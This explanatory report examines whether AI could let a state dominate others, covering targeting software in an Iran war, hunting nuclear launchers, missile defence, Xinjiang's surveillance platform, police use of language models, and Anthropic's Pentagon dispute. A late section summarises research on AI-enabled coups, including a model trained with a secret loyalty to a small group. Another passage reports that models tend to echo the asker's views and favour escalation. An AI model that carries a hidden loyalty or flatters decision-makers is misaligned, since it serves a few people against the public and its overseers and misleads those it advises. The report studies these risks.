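Holding out has badly hurt Iran's economy, which the International Monetary Fund expects to shrink by 7.6 percent in 2026, according to Al-Sharif, in *Trump's 'no war, no peace' strategy on Iran has run its course*. The war had cost the United States $48.3 billion by late November, not counting repairs to its bases. The blockade may yet force concessions. If it does, much of the credit will belong to the American navy, which could have blockaded Iran without Maven.

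The United States could have bombed Iran for longer or invaded, so the outcome does not show the most that its military could do. But it held back for reasons that included the war's cost and its unpopularity at home, and choosing targets faster does little about either. An invasion would also have needed soldiers to occupy a large country, the same problem that Forrestal saw in a war with the Soviet Union.

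American officials predicted the speed of targeting much better than the course of the war. In 2025 the geospatial agency's director said that Army leaders wanted units to make 1,000 good decisions about targets in an hour. Trump expected the war to last four or five weeks. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*, Manson says she thinks AI might help with questions such as whether Iran would give in, if officials asked them. But she warns that models' answers tend to match the views of the person asking, and that in several studies they favoured escalation. A model might therefore have reinforced Trump's expectation of a short war.

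### How much carries over to a war with China

Project Maven's founders were thinking of China rather than Iran. The United States might never win air superiority against China, so it could have to keep relying on long-range missiles, as in the expensive first phase of the Iran campaign, until they ran out. China could also jam radio links and attack satellites, which would cut off some of the data Maven depends on. China is putting AI into its own targeting too, so both sides would be making decisions faster.

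Nuclear weapons make a bigger difference. American forces struck more than 2,000 command-and-control targets in Iran, such as headquarters and communications sites. A nuclear power under such an attack might think the United States was trying to destroy its ability to retaliate, and use its weapons while it still could. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the United States could attack its command system without risking American cities, and it still did not achieve its aims.

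AI analysis may be more valuable in a war over Taiwan than it was in Iran. Hundreds of Chinese ships and aircraft might be moving at once, and neither side could prepare a full list of targets in advance, so analysis could be a bottleneck. The American commander in the Pacific, Admiral Samuel Paparo, has talked of using large numbers of drones and other autonomous weapons to hold off an invasion for a month while more forces arrive. This aim is much more modest than the one in Iran. To defend Taiwan, the United States would have to sink enough of the invasion fleet, but it would not have to make China surrender or give up anything it already had.

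The technology for this is less mature than the software used in Iran. Manson reports that Maven's algorithms could sometimes recognise Chinese destroyers, but sea spray on a drone boat's camera could make them lose track of a ship. Engineers also had trouble fitting the algorithms to drones from different manufacturers. Even if they solve these problems, sinking an invasion fleet would leave China's nuclear forces intact. To dominate China, the United States would also have to find and destroy those forces, which China hides far more carefully than its destroyers.

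## Finding submarines and mobile missiles

To dominate a nuclear power, an AI leader would have to find that country's hidden weapons. Russia and China keep some of their missiles in underground silos, which satellites can photograph. Others are on submarines, or on large trucks that can leave their bases and hide in forests or tunnels. These hidden launchers provide much of each country's second-strike capability. A leader that could track all of one country's launchers at once might destroy them together, and then threaten that country's cities without fearing for its own.

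### Why a few survivors are enough

Press argues in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* that nuclear deterrence is strong because of the physical properties of the weapons. They are small, so a state can hide them easily. Each one does so much damage that an attacker has to destroy nearly all of them. Any that survive will probably reach their targets, because missile defences let some missiles through.

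Concrete silos used to protect missiles fairly well because attacking warheads tended to miss. By Press's figures, two warheads from an American Minuteman III missile had about a 79 percent chance of destroying a Russian silo in 1985. Better guidance has raised that to about 96 percent. It also lets planners aim three or more warheads at one silo. They used to stop at two because they feared the first explosion would wreck the warheads behind it. As silos become less safe, states depend more on hiding their missiles.

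### The arithmetic of destroying every launcher

If an attacker has a probability *p* of destroying each of *n* launchers, independently of the others, the chance of destroying them all is *p*ⁿ. With *p* at 0.99 and 100 launchers, that chance is only about 37 percent. The chance that exactly one survives is also about 37 percent, and the chance that two or more survive is about 26 percent.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Expected survivors out of 100 | Chance that none survives |
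|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.95% | 0.05 | 95% |

An attacker who wants to be 95 percent sure of destroying all of 100 launchers can miss only about one in 2,000. Against silos, the attacker can reach that level by using more warheads. If two warheads together have a 96 percent chance of destroying a silo, each has an 80 percent chance alone, and five per silo would destroy all of 100 silos with a probability of about 97 percent. Extra warheads help much less against a truck if the attacker doesn't know where it is.

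Under this formula, an attacker's chances are better when there are few targets. In the blog post *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale argues that in a surprise attack in peacetime, when mobile launchers are mostly parked at their bases, only a handful of submarines would be in unknown positions. With five submarines and *p* at 0.99, the chance of sinking them all is 95 percent. But nobody has shown publicly that *p* is close to 0.99 for a quiet submarine, and a single surviving submarine may carry dozens of warheads.

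The assumption of independence matters even more than the number of targets. It is reasonable if launchers survive for unrelated reasons, such as a cloud over one and a faulty missile aimed at another, but not if one breakthrough exposes every launcher at once, perhaps by picking up a signal they all give off. Suppose such a method has a 90 percent chance of working. The attacker destroys each launcher with a probability of 0.9999 if it works and 0.5 if it doesn't, so on average each launcher has a 95 percent chance of being destroyed. If the launchers' fates were independent, the attacker would have a 0.6 percent chance of destroying all 100. Because they all depend on whether the same method works, the chance is 89 percent.

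The same dependence makes failure much worse. In the other 10 percent of cases, about 50 launchers survive and can fire back. One countermeasure could also hide all the launchers again, much as adding a fourth rotor to Enigma hid every Atlantic U-boat from Bletchley on the same day. An attacker would need to know whether the method still worked on the morning of the attack.

### Following trucks from space

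A mobile launcher can move after an attacker finds it. A truck driving at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 10 kilometres after ten minutes, an area of about 300 square kilometres. After half an hour, roughly the flight time of an intercontinental missile, the area is about 2,800 square kilometres. The attacker therefore has to keep tracking the truck while its own missile is in the air, and then correct that missile's aim. According to Press, however, American nuclear weapons generally do not rely on outside signals for guidance, because an enemy could jam or corrupt those signals. Closer or faster weapons would give the truck less time to move, and so would a drone already circling above it.

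Radar satellites are the main candidate for this kind of monitoring because radar works at night and through cloud. One radar mode detects moving vehicles but loses them when they park. Another images the ground and is better for parked vehicles. An attacker has to use both modes across a whole country. The Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example* (2021) points out that some launchers will be hidden when the attacker decides whether to strike, so the attacker must already have tracked the entire force for days or even weeks.

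*Hide and Seek*, MacDonald's doctoral thesis at MIT, simulated several constellations of radar satellites and attacks on different nuclear forces. Tracking mobile missile launchers required at least 50 satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars. MacDonald also found countermeasures that were cheap or already available to states, and concluded that such satellites were unlikely to threaten mobile missiles seriously.

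That was in 2021, and the United States has since started putting such satellites into orbit. *Space Force preps infrastructure, operators for target-tracking mission* (Albon, 2025) reported a plan to launch the first satellites for tracking ground vehicles within a year. In August 2026 the Space Force activated a squadron to track targets from space (Edwards, 2026, *Space Force Activates 77th Surveillance Squadron for Space-Based Target Tracking*). The first satellites for tracking aircraft went up that September (Defense Daily, *SB-AMTI Gets $6 Billion Less in Senate Bill Than Envisioned by DAF*).

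The Space Force seems to be giving priority to tracking aircraft for now. For fiscal 2027, it requested more than $7 billion for satellites that track aircraft and $1 billion for satellites that track targets on the ground, according to Defense Daily's *Space Force Requests More Than $8 Billion For Space-Based AMTI*. Officials say they have made much progress on the problem of tracking moving targets from space, but they have not explained why, according to Defense Daily's *U.S. Space Force Pins Hopes on Space-Based Radar Systems*. Their claim may reflect a real solution or an effort to defend a budget.

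### Listening for submarines and sensing their hulls

Radar and light do not travel far through seawater, so submarine hunters mostly listen. This worked very well in the Cold War. Press writes that at times the United States was tracking and trailing every Soviet submarine, and that the Soviet Union often did not know who was ahead. He calls submarines "fail-deadly" because a breakthrough in detection can make the safest part of a country's arsenal the most exposed without any sign of the change.

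For a while, the United States had something close to the capability people now expect from AI, at least at sea. It did not dominate the Soviet Union, which also had nuclear forces on land. The case is still worrying for anyone who trusts submarines to stay hidden today, since the Soviet navy presumably trusted its own.

Better microphones will not find every submarine. Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that physics limits how much useful noise gets through churning seawater. A navy can get around this limit by moving its sensors closer to the submarine. According to the Modern War Institute at West Point, Chinese analysts have discussed using groups of underwater drones to follow American missile submarines through narrow passages. A drone that detects a submarine leaving port does not have to search the ocean for it, but must keep up with it.

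A submarine's steel hull also slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field. The distortion fades with the cube of distance, so a detector with ten times the range must be a thousand times as sensitive. Detectors made from superconductors, which carry current without resistance, can be extremely sensitive, but they need intense cooling. Pruet and colleagues think superconductors that work at higher temperatures would make it more practical to spread such detectors over a large area. When they wrote in February 2026, AI was beginning to show promise in the search for these materials, but nobody had confirmed a breakthrough.

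A more sensitive detector also picks up more background signals, including natural changes in the magnetic field. AI could help most directly by learning to distinguish a submarine from that background. Quantum sensors use the behaviour of single atoms or particles to measure very weak fields, and Press adds that even sceptics expect fairly mature ones in roughly a decade. The Modern War Institute mentions stranger possibilities, such as detecting a submarine's wake or the tiny change in temperature it leaves behind.

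### Combining weak signals

AI could also make several mediocre sensors work together as a good one. Suppose a country has 100 missile launchers and a million other trucks. A radar system that flags 99 percent of the launchers and only 0.1 percent of the trucks would still produce 1,000 false alarms along with 99 launchers. A second system, equally accurate, listens for radio signals. If the attacker counts only the vehicles that both systems flag, and the two systems make unrelated mistakes, it is left with about 98 launchers and one truck.

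The two systems may start making the same mistakes once the other side tries to cause them. A decoy with the right shape and a cheap transmitter would fool both. The attacker in the example also misses two real launchers because it requires both systems to flag a vehicle. It could include vehicles that only one system flags, but then it would have far more targets.

| Method | What states have shown by 2026 | What remains a projection |
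|---|---|---|
| Radar satellites | Satellites for tracking aircraft are in orbit, with no public results | Following a whole force of mobile missiles for days |
| Underwater listening | The United States at times trailed every Soviet submarine | Finding today's quietest submarines across an ocean |
| Magnetic detection | Detection at short range | Large networks of superconducting or quantum sensors |
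| Wakes and temperature | No reliable public demonstration | Use in routine searches |
| AI that combines sensors | Faster targeting in the Iran war | Finding nearly every launcher of a state that uses good decoys |

The Iran war is the best recent public test of hunting for missiles on land. The American campaign lasted 38 days, and its forces had Maven and controlled the air over much of the country. In April 2026 the White House said they had destroyed most of Iran's missile launchers, but Iranian launches rose again in late November, more than seven months after the campaign ended. Destroying most of the launchers is a considerable success against a country with only conventional missiles, but the same result would have been catastrophic if Iran's remaining missiles had carried nuclear warheads.

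### From a wrestling match to an auction

The fullest case that AI will not overcome these obstacles is James Fearon's chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND. He intends his argument to apply to any AI, from today's models to a superintelligence.

Fearon compares a war between states without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the bigger and more skilful side can win even if it cares less about winning. Nuclear weapons turn the contest into an auction, because a state can destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. In a serious crisis, each side "bids" by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war or, in the worst case, by using a few nuclear weapons. A side that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so the outcome depends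 heavily on which side cares more about winning.

On this view, a huge economy and superb drones would make an AI leader much better at fighting but only slightly better at winning contests of resolve. Kim Jong Un probably cares more about staying in power than any American president cares about removing him, and making America richer would not change that.

A state can use the auction to protect only what it values enough to bid for. Goldstein and Salib think that if the United States lost the AI race, it could still defend its own territory but probably could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. The leader could win there, and in wars between other countries, through ordinary military superiority. That would be a large change in the balance of power, but it would not be domination.

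To bring back the wrestling match, the leader would need either a first strike that disarmed its rival or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon doubts that AI could deliver either one, partly because the rival has so many possible countermeasures:

- It can build decoys, or keep bombers in the air.
- It can move missile submarines into large lakes such as Baikal, where an enemy navy cannot follow.
- It can choose routes by tossing a coin, which no intelligence can predict without information it has no way to get.
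- It can cut its nuclear command system off from outside networks, and give its crews printed code tables.
- It can hide weapons on the seabed, or smuggle them into the leader's own cities as traffickers smuggle drugs.

Few of these need AI as good as the leader's. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo that could travel very long distances underwater, apparently in part out of worry about American missile defence.

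A cyberattack might disable the rival's command system without damaging the missiles. Fearon expects the effect to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the rival restored the system.

He also argues that nobody can rehearse a first strike in full. The attacker could test each missile and sensor separately and simulate the whole attack. But thousands of steps would have to go right together while the rival tried to stop the attack, and the first full trial would be the war itself. If an AI estimated a 99 percent chance of success, its owner would have no record of similar attacks to check that estimate against. Air traffic control is also complicated, but engineers can improve it after each failure.

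This seems to be the best part of Fearon's argument, because it holds even if the sensors are very good. The argument from countermeasures depends more on time. A state can disconnect a computer in a day, but a new class of submarine takes many years. The rival also has to know that it is in danger, and the Soviet navy often did not. Fearon accepts that the speed of the response would depend on politics and organisation. He also concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a rival's leaders, although he considers that fanciful and thinks nuclear weapons would then be among the lesser problems.

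### What more computing cannot settle

Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, reaches a similar conclusion from computer science. He argues in a 2023 book that more sensors and better computers cannot be counted on to remove the uncertainty of war. Lin (2025) reviews the book favourably in *More Data Is Not the Answer*.

One of his reasons is that data may be false. A radar may be faulty, or an enemy may have planted the evidence. The analyst needs a theory of which reports are unreliable, but any data supporting that theory could also be false.

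His other reason is that the computation needed can grow faster than the data. Suppose a satellite sees ten identical trucks on each of two passes. There are about 3.6 million ways to match the first ten to the second. A third pass that also shows ten trucks raises the number to about 13 trillion. There is a fast method for finding the best match between two passes. For three or more, the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and finding one would settle the question of P versus NP.

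Lin raises two objections. These results describe the worst case, which may rarely occur with real roads and launchers. Computers can also find approximate answers to many problems that are too hard to solve exactly. A tracking program can rule out most of the 13 trillion possibilities from how fast trucks drive and where the roads go.

The objections weaken the claim that AI could never track a mobile force. But an approximate answer is less useful to an attacker than to, say, a delivery company, because an attacker that misplaces two launchers in a hundred may lose two cities. The defender can also try to create the worst case for tracking by sending out identical trucks that cross paths under a bridge. Geist thinks AI would be more useful for this kind of deception than for seeing through it. The defender knows its own launchers and can test each trick against its own sensors, while the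 attacker has to guess which tricks it will face.

### The case for the hunters

Other analysts think technology has favoured the attacker for years. Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that better accuracy and sensing are making it harder for states to protect their arsenals. Counterforce means attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons instead of its cities. Lieber and Press wanted the United States to get better at it and to avoid cutting its own arsenal.

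MacDonald and the physicist Rachel Carr replied in a letter that many technologies were certainly improving, but that a claim of a new era needed much stronger evidence. They wrote it before MacDonald finished the thesis on radar satellites, and it did not persuade the other side. Press complains that critics examine each new sensor alone and then show that it cannot do the whole job. That complaint applies to the thesis, which dealt only with radar in space. In practice, hunters spend years learning where a rival's submarines and missile trucks go, how they communicate and which narrow passages they use. They put their sensors in those places and practise on the rival's ordinary patrols.

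These rehearsals address part of Fearon's objection, since following a real submarine realistically tests whether the hunter can find it. They can't test whether the hunter could sink all the submarines in the same few minutes, or how the crews would behave once they expected an attack.

Outsiders cannot settle the dispute. Press says that only people in a few Pentagon offices know the state of the contest at any moment, and that even the Russians and Chinese are probably unsure how safe their forces are. Despite his view of the technology, he thinks a country can still build a force that will survive if it combines hardened sites with mobile launchers and doesn't rely on submarines alone. Fearon would probably agree, and the two differ mainly on how much effort this will take and whether governments will make that effort in time.

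AI could shorten that time. Pruet and colleagues imagine undersea sensing advancing ten times faster from 2030. They calculate that before the last of the United States' twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines first went on patrol, the science of detection would already be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of that submarine's life.

Faster science would not speed up a sensor network by the same amount, because the leader would still have to build it and lay it across an ocean, where a rival might notice. The rival could also field decoys sooner than new submarines. The Modern War Institute suggests underwater drones that imitate a missile submarine and adjust their signatures. But if only the leader had the faster science, its rival would be designing decoys for sensors it did not understand. This is the most plausible way for hiding to fail, and it requires a large,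 secret lead in AI as well as the industry to exploit it.

### Shooting down what is left

An attacker that misses a few launchers could still escape retaliation if it shot down their missiles. The United States has 44 interceptors for use against intercontinental missiles, each with about a 55 percent chance of a hit, according to Pimpale. If it fired four at each warhead, it could engage eleven warheads, with a 96 percent chance of stopping each one. The chance of stopping all eleven would be only 63 percent, and one submarine can carry more than eleven.

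Defences are more dangerous to deterrence when they follow a first strike. Suppose a strike has a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 100 single-warhead launchers, and defences have a 90 percent chance of stopping each surviving warhead. Either one alone would have less than a 1 percent chance of preventing all damage. Together, they would fail against an average of one launcher in 200, which gives a 61 percent chance that nothing gets through. If each launcher carried four warheads, that chance would drop to about 18 percent, so adding warheads is an obvious countermeasure.

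Some of the technology is improving quickly. Press says that new semiconductors have made American naval radars 35 times more sensitive. Because a radar echo fades with the fourth power of distance, this gives them about 2.4 times the range. A few ships can then defend a much larger area and have time for a second shot if the first misses. He expects such defences to "mop up" a few survivors, but not to become impenetrable.

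President Trump's Golden Dome programme includes satellites that would ram missiles while their engines are still burning, before they can release warheads and decoys. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) shows that the number of satellites needed depends heavily on how long the target missile's engines burn. The satellites are always moving, so only a few are near the launch site at any time. As a rough guide, an interceptor with half the time can cover half the distance and a quarter of the area, so the defender needs four times as many. A rival could therefore multiply the cost of the system by building missiles that burn faster. The satellites also fall out of orbit, so the defender has to keep replacing them.

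AI might design cheaper interceptors and an automated factory might produce them by the thousand, which would make a nearly perfect defence much easier to imagine than it is now. Fearon still thinks a rival would find other ways to deliver its weapons, such as missiles that change course unpredictably, drones released near a port, or bombs already hidden in a city. Each would have to evade the same AI, which might be searching cargo and watching harbours, but the rival would need only one to work. However, a government that had to rely on smuggled bombs would struggle to prove it had them and to keep control of them.

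### Why a false belief can be dangerous

Leaders act on what they think a rival can do. According to CSIS, stable deterrence requires that both sides be able to retaliate and that neither have a reason to attack first for fear of being attacked.

A simple calculation shows how exposing a rival's forces can create a reason to strike first. Suppose a government expects to lose 50 cities if its rival strikes first, and 40 to the rival's hidden weapons if it strikes first instead. Attacking would reduce its expected losses only if it thought its rival was at least 80 percent likely to attack. If it then comes to believe that new sensors have exposed most of those weapons, so that it would lose only 5 cities by striking first, the threshold falls to 10 percent. In a bad crisis, a government might easily think an attack that likely.

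The rival can do the same calculation. If it thinks its launchers are exposed, it will expect an attack and have more reason to fire first, which gives the other government more reason to worry. This can happen even if the sensors don't work. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, regardless of what it can do. Fearon thinks a planned surprise attack in peacetime is unlikely, and worries more about this mutual fear during a crisis or at the start of a war.

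Uncertainty might also make leaders more careful. The Modern War Institute points out that a government that cannot tell real launchers from decoys has less confidence in a first strike. But uncertainty has this effect only if the government is aware of it. If an AI gave a confident but mistaken estimate, leaders would lose that caution even though a strike would be just as dangerous.

Some remedies for exposed forces are risky. A state might fire as soon as its radars indicated an attack, or let more officers order a launch in case the leader was killed. It might also build a "dead hand", a system that launches automatically if the leadership is destroyed. Russia reportedly maintains a partly automatic Soviet-era system, and North Korea said in 2022 that an attack on its nuclear command would trigger an automatic and immediate nuclear strike. Goldstein and Salib warn that such measures would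 greatly raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch. A state that felt exposed might also launch a preventive attack before its rival's sensors were ready, or sabotage the AI programme behind them.

A safer remedy is for a state to spread its weapons over more kinds of launcher, so that no single discovery exposes them all. It then has less reason to treat every ambiguous radar signal as the start of an attack. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) also proposes that nuclear powers commit to human control over any use of the weapons and move away from plans for immediate retaliation. A government would find it very hard to keep the commitment on retaliation if it feared that its missiles would be destroyed within half an hour.

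## Police monitoring in Xinjiang, and who controls such systems

A state that disarmed its rivals would still have to stop them from rearming or rebelling, perhaps for decades. In the past this would have taken an occupying army and many informers. Automated monitoring might make it cheaper. The best-documented attempt to monitor a whole population this way is in Xinjiang, the region of north-western China where about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live. From 2017 the authorities locked up hundreds of thousands of people, using a computer system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) to help choose them.

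### What the platform recorded

Police and other officials use a phone app to send information to the platform and receive orders from it. The campaign group Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app in early 2018 and had Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse-engineer it. The group's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) describes in detail what the app required officials to do. It gives less detail about the central computers because the investigators never logged in.

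Officials entered each person's height, blood type, religion, bank account and car. Much of the other data was collected automatically. Some cameras recognised faces, checkpoints logged identity cards, and "wifi sniffers" recorded the unique addresses of nearby phones. The platform also drew on records of electricity use, petrol stations and parcel deliveries. It filed all of this under the person's national identity number, so police could trace where they had been.

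The app listed 36 types of person for special attention, including people who had made the pilgrimage to Mecca without permission, used too much electricity or seldom used their front door. It also treated 51 internet tools as suspicious, WhatsApp among them. Many of the rules seem to have been simple if-then statements, such as one that required an investigation if a car's driver was not its registered owner. Rules like this don't need AI, unlike recognising a face in a crowd, and Human Rights Watch could not tell whether the central system did anything more sophisticated.

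A flag led to what the app called an investigative mission. An officer received the person's details and a list of questions, went to the house, sometimes searched the person's phone, and recorded whether he or she seemed suspicious.

### From a flag to a camp

In one week of June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in four prefectures of southern Xinjiang. The figure comes from the Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017), a leaked confidential notice to local Communist Party and police chiefs.

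| What officials did | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent them to "education and training" camps | 15,683 | 64% |
| Detained them as criminal suspects | 706 | 3% |
| Put them under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Could not detain them for the time being | 5,508 | 23% |

Officials locked up almost nine in ten of the people flagged, not counting those they could not detain yet. The proportion varied a lot from place to place. Hotan prefecture sent 75 percent of the people flagged there to camps, while Kizilsu sent 28 percent. Both prefectures used the same platform, so local officials probably caused much of the gap, though the people flagged may also have differed.

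Few of the detainees seem to have been dangerous. Human Rights Watch (2020) analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture whom the platform had apparently flagged. The authorities gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for detaining about 10 percent of them, but did not accuse even these people of violence. One woman was on the list because she had received four calls from a foreign number, which reached her sister when Human Rights Watch rang it.

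The fullest count for a single place comes from files that a hacker took from police computers in Konasheher county. Zenz (2022), in *The Xinjiang Police Files*, calculates that 12.3 to 12.7 percent of the county's adults from ethnic minorities were in camps, detention centres or prisons in 2018. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists puts the number at about 23,000 people. Estimates for the whole region reach a million.

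The Chinese government called the documents leaked in 2019, which included the bulletin, "pure fabrication and fake news", and said the camps were vocational training centres. But several separate leaks are consistent with one another, and Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 names on the Aksu list as those of close relatives.

### What the software did and what people did

| Step | Software | People |
|---|---|---|
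| Collecting data | Logged faces, phones, cars and identity cards | Visited homes and typed in the answers |
| Flagging | Compared records with the rules | Wrote the rules |
| Investigating | Sent an officer the person's details | Questioned the person and searched phones |
| Detaining | Stored the result | Chose the punishment, built the camps and guarded them |

The last two steps took an enormous amount of labour. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials from government offices and state companies to visit families regularly and watch them. Later the authorities made officials stay in Muslims' homes.

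The number of detainees also depended on political orders, which would have filled the camps even without computers. An official told Human Rights Watch that at first the police arrested people for things like spreading terrorist videos. Then every area received an arrest quota, and the police began arresting drunks, people who argued with neighbours and people they considered lazy.

The software probably mattered most because it made mass repression compatible with a modern economy. Under Mao Zedong, police could detain anyone who left the place where they were registered to live. China gave up most of these controls after 1979, when its economy needed workers who could move. With the software, police could confine some people to their homes or districts and let others travel to work, using checkpoints to enforce the restrictions.

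It also helped the leadership watch its own officials. The app scored them on the tasks they completed, and during the campaign the authorities detained officials they considered disloyal. Some officials still cheated. The same official described asking villagers leading questions, such as whether they had just been working in the fields, and recording that everything was fine. There were too many missions to do properly, and he thought his colleagues were tired or had troubled consciences.

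The platform gave the government a long list of people with foreign relatives, borrowed phones and religious habits. This was useful for intimidating a population but poor at finding terrorists. Planners had expected something more precise, and in 2016 the state-owned company that built the platform said it would predict terrorism from unusual behaviour.

### What language models add

A simple rule can flag a call to a foreign number, but a language model can also summarize a transcript of the call, including whether two sisters were discussing a wedding or a protest. It can then combine the call with a train booking and an online complaint, and answer an officer's questions about all three.

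The bigger change is in how much an agency can read. Suppose a city has ten million people, each of whom writes or says 1,000 recorded words a day. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours can read 120,000 words, so reading everything would take about 83,000 people, slightly fewer than the roughly 91,000 whom East Germany's secret police employed in 1989. If an AI model can read a million words for ten cents, the same job costs $1,000 a day. Human analysts could only sample the material or search it for keywords, so most people could reasonably hope that nobody was reading their messages.

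Chinese police have begun to use such models. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, collected public announcements and purchasing documents. In February 2025 the city of Hangzhou said it had added a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to its "City Brain", which processes data from across the city. That month, police in Weiyuan county, Gansu province, said their DeepSeek platform could analyse suspects' movements and help decide where to send officers. The government is also paying for models that monitor text, audio and video in Uyghur and Tibetan, because most commercial models handle these languages poorly.

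Ryan and colleagues judged that these uses were still at a fairly early stage, and police announcements may describe hopes more than working systems. Even online censorship, much of which AI now carries out, still needed human reviewers for cultural and political judgement. Their study was published in December 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so the police may now be further along.

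Evidence from American companies is more anecdotal. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user, probably connected to a Chinese government body, who asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records to warn about "high-risk" Uyghurs. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone built it. In February 2026 the company reported that another user, associated with Chinese law enforcement, had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on covert campaigns against critics. OpenAI called that effort "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), which suggests that silencing critics still took many people. However, OpenAI sees only its own users, and a police force can run DeepSeek's models on its own computers.

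### Ruling with fewer helpers

Rulers have always depended on other people's obedience. In August 1991, hardliners who tried to take over the Soviet government failed within three days, partly because an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check, because a small group would no longer need the consent of soldiers, officials and engineers if machines could do their work.

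They describe several ways this could happen. A head of state might replace staff with AI systems that obey only him. Someone who helps train a model might give it a secret loyalty, which would spread as the armed forces and other agencies adopted the model. Or a few people might keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup, hack their opponents and design weapons. The conspirators could be officials or the heads of an AI company.

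Monitoring threatens people's ability to organise in secret, which is another check on rulers. A government that most of its citizens hate can survive if each of them thinks the others will stay at home. They need to meet or talk to find out otherwise. If the police can read every message, they can arrest the first few people who suggest a meeting.

China's 2022 protests against Covid lockdowns are mixed evidence for this. Ryan and colleagues say that police identified and visited even protesters who had covered their faces and never dealt with an officer. But the surveillance had not prevented the protests, and within weeks the government dropped most of the restrictions, though it also had other reasons to.

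The two effects would reinforce each other. Xinjiang's system needed hundreds of thousands of helpers, who grew tired and sometimes lied to protect a neighbour. A model reading the same reports would not get tired or lie for a neighbour. For now, people still have to knock on doors and guard the camps, so a ruler would need capable robots as well as language models to do without human helpers.

### False alarms and evasion

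Mass monitoring produces many false alarms, as does searching for missile launchers among ordinary trucks. Suppose 1,300 of Xinjiang's 13 million Turkic Muslims were planning violence, and a system flagged 99 percent of them and 1 percent of the rest. It would flag about 130,000 innocent people and 1,290 plotters, a ratio of about 100 to 1.

Such errors would ruin a police force that had to prove its cases in court. They matter much less to a government willing to lock up everyone on the list, and the resulting fear may even help it. Errors are therefore a weaker protection against surveillance than against a nuclear first strike, since a ruler may be able to tolerate missing a few dissidents every day for years. They still harm the government, because they fill camps, take workers from their jobs and give loyal people a reason to hate it.

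Evading this monitoring is also difficult. Anyone in Xinjiang who gave up a smartphone, or kept switching one off, risked being flagged. Some people got around the system by using other people's documents. The June 2017 bulletin reports problems with phones registered in false names and dead people's papers still in use. Better face recognition would catch some of this. People can also speak in private or agree on a code. A model that reads everything will sometimes misinterpret a joke or report a connection that doesn't exist.

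None of this determines who should succeed a ruler who dies, or stops the people who run the system from fighting over it. Monitoring could make a regime much harder for the public to overthrow while leaving it just as vulnerable to conflict among its leaders.

### Extending control to another country

China had governed Xinjiang for decades before it built the platform. It already issued the identity cards, employed the police and could send an official into any home. A state that wanted the same control over a foreign country would have to occupy it or find a local government willing to do the work. Language models could help that state with translation but could not set up the checkpoints.

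China's monitoring has been much weaker beyond its borders. *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 2* (2017) reports that the platform had picked out 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had taken foreign nationality and were applying for Chinese visas. Police could question their relatives or wait for them to arrive. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) found online activity against dissidents around the world that matched some of the tactics its user had described. Such campaigns can frighten and discredit people, but China can't use them to send anyone to a camp.

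An AI leader might not need to police foreigners so closely. To keep a disarmed rival from rearming, it could watch weapons factories, nuclear plants and large data centres, which are far fewer than people and much harder to hide. This would resemble the inspections that Baruch proposed in 1946 and Stalin rejected, except that a disarmed country could not refuse them. It seems a more plausible route to lasting domination than policing the whole world as China polices Xinjiang, though the leader would still have to disarm the rival first.

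### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A government that wants AI for surveillance or war may have to get it from a company that objects to some of those uses. Anthropic signed its $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and American forces used Claude on classified systems, including the Maven targeting software. The company wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. In February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth asked Anthropic to drop its limits, and the company refused.

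The two positions differ, even though mass surveillance is often illegal, because lawmakers wrote most surveillance laws when no agency could read everything it collected. If the law lets an agency gather records in bulk and does not restrict how it uses software to analyze them, a promise to obey the law rules out very little.

On 3 March Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. This shut the company out of Pentagon contracts and allowed the department to stop other contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026).

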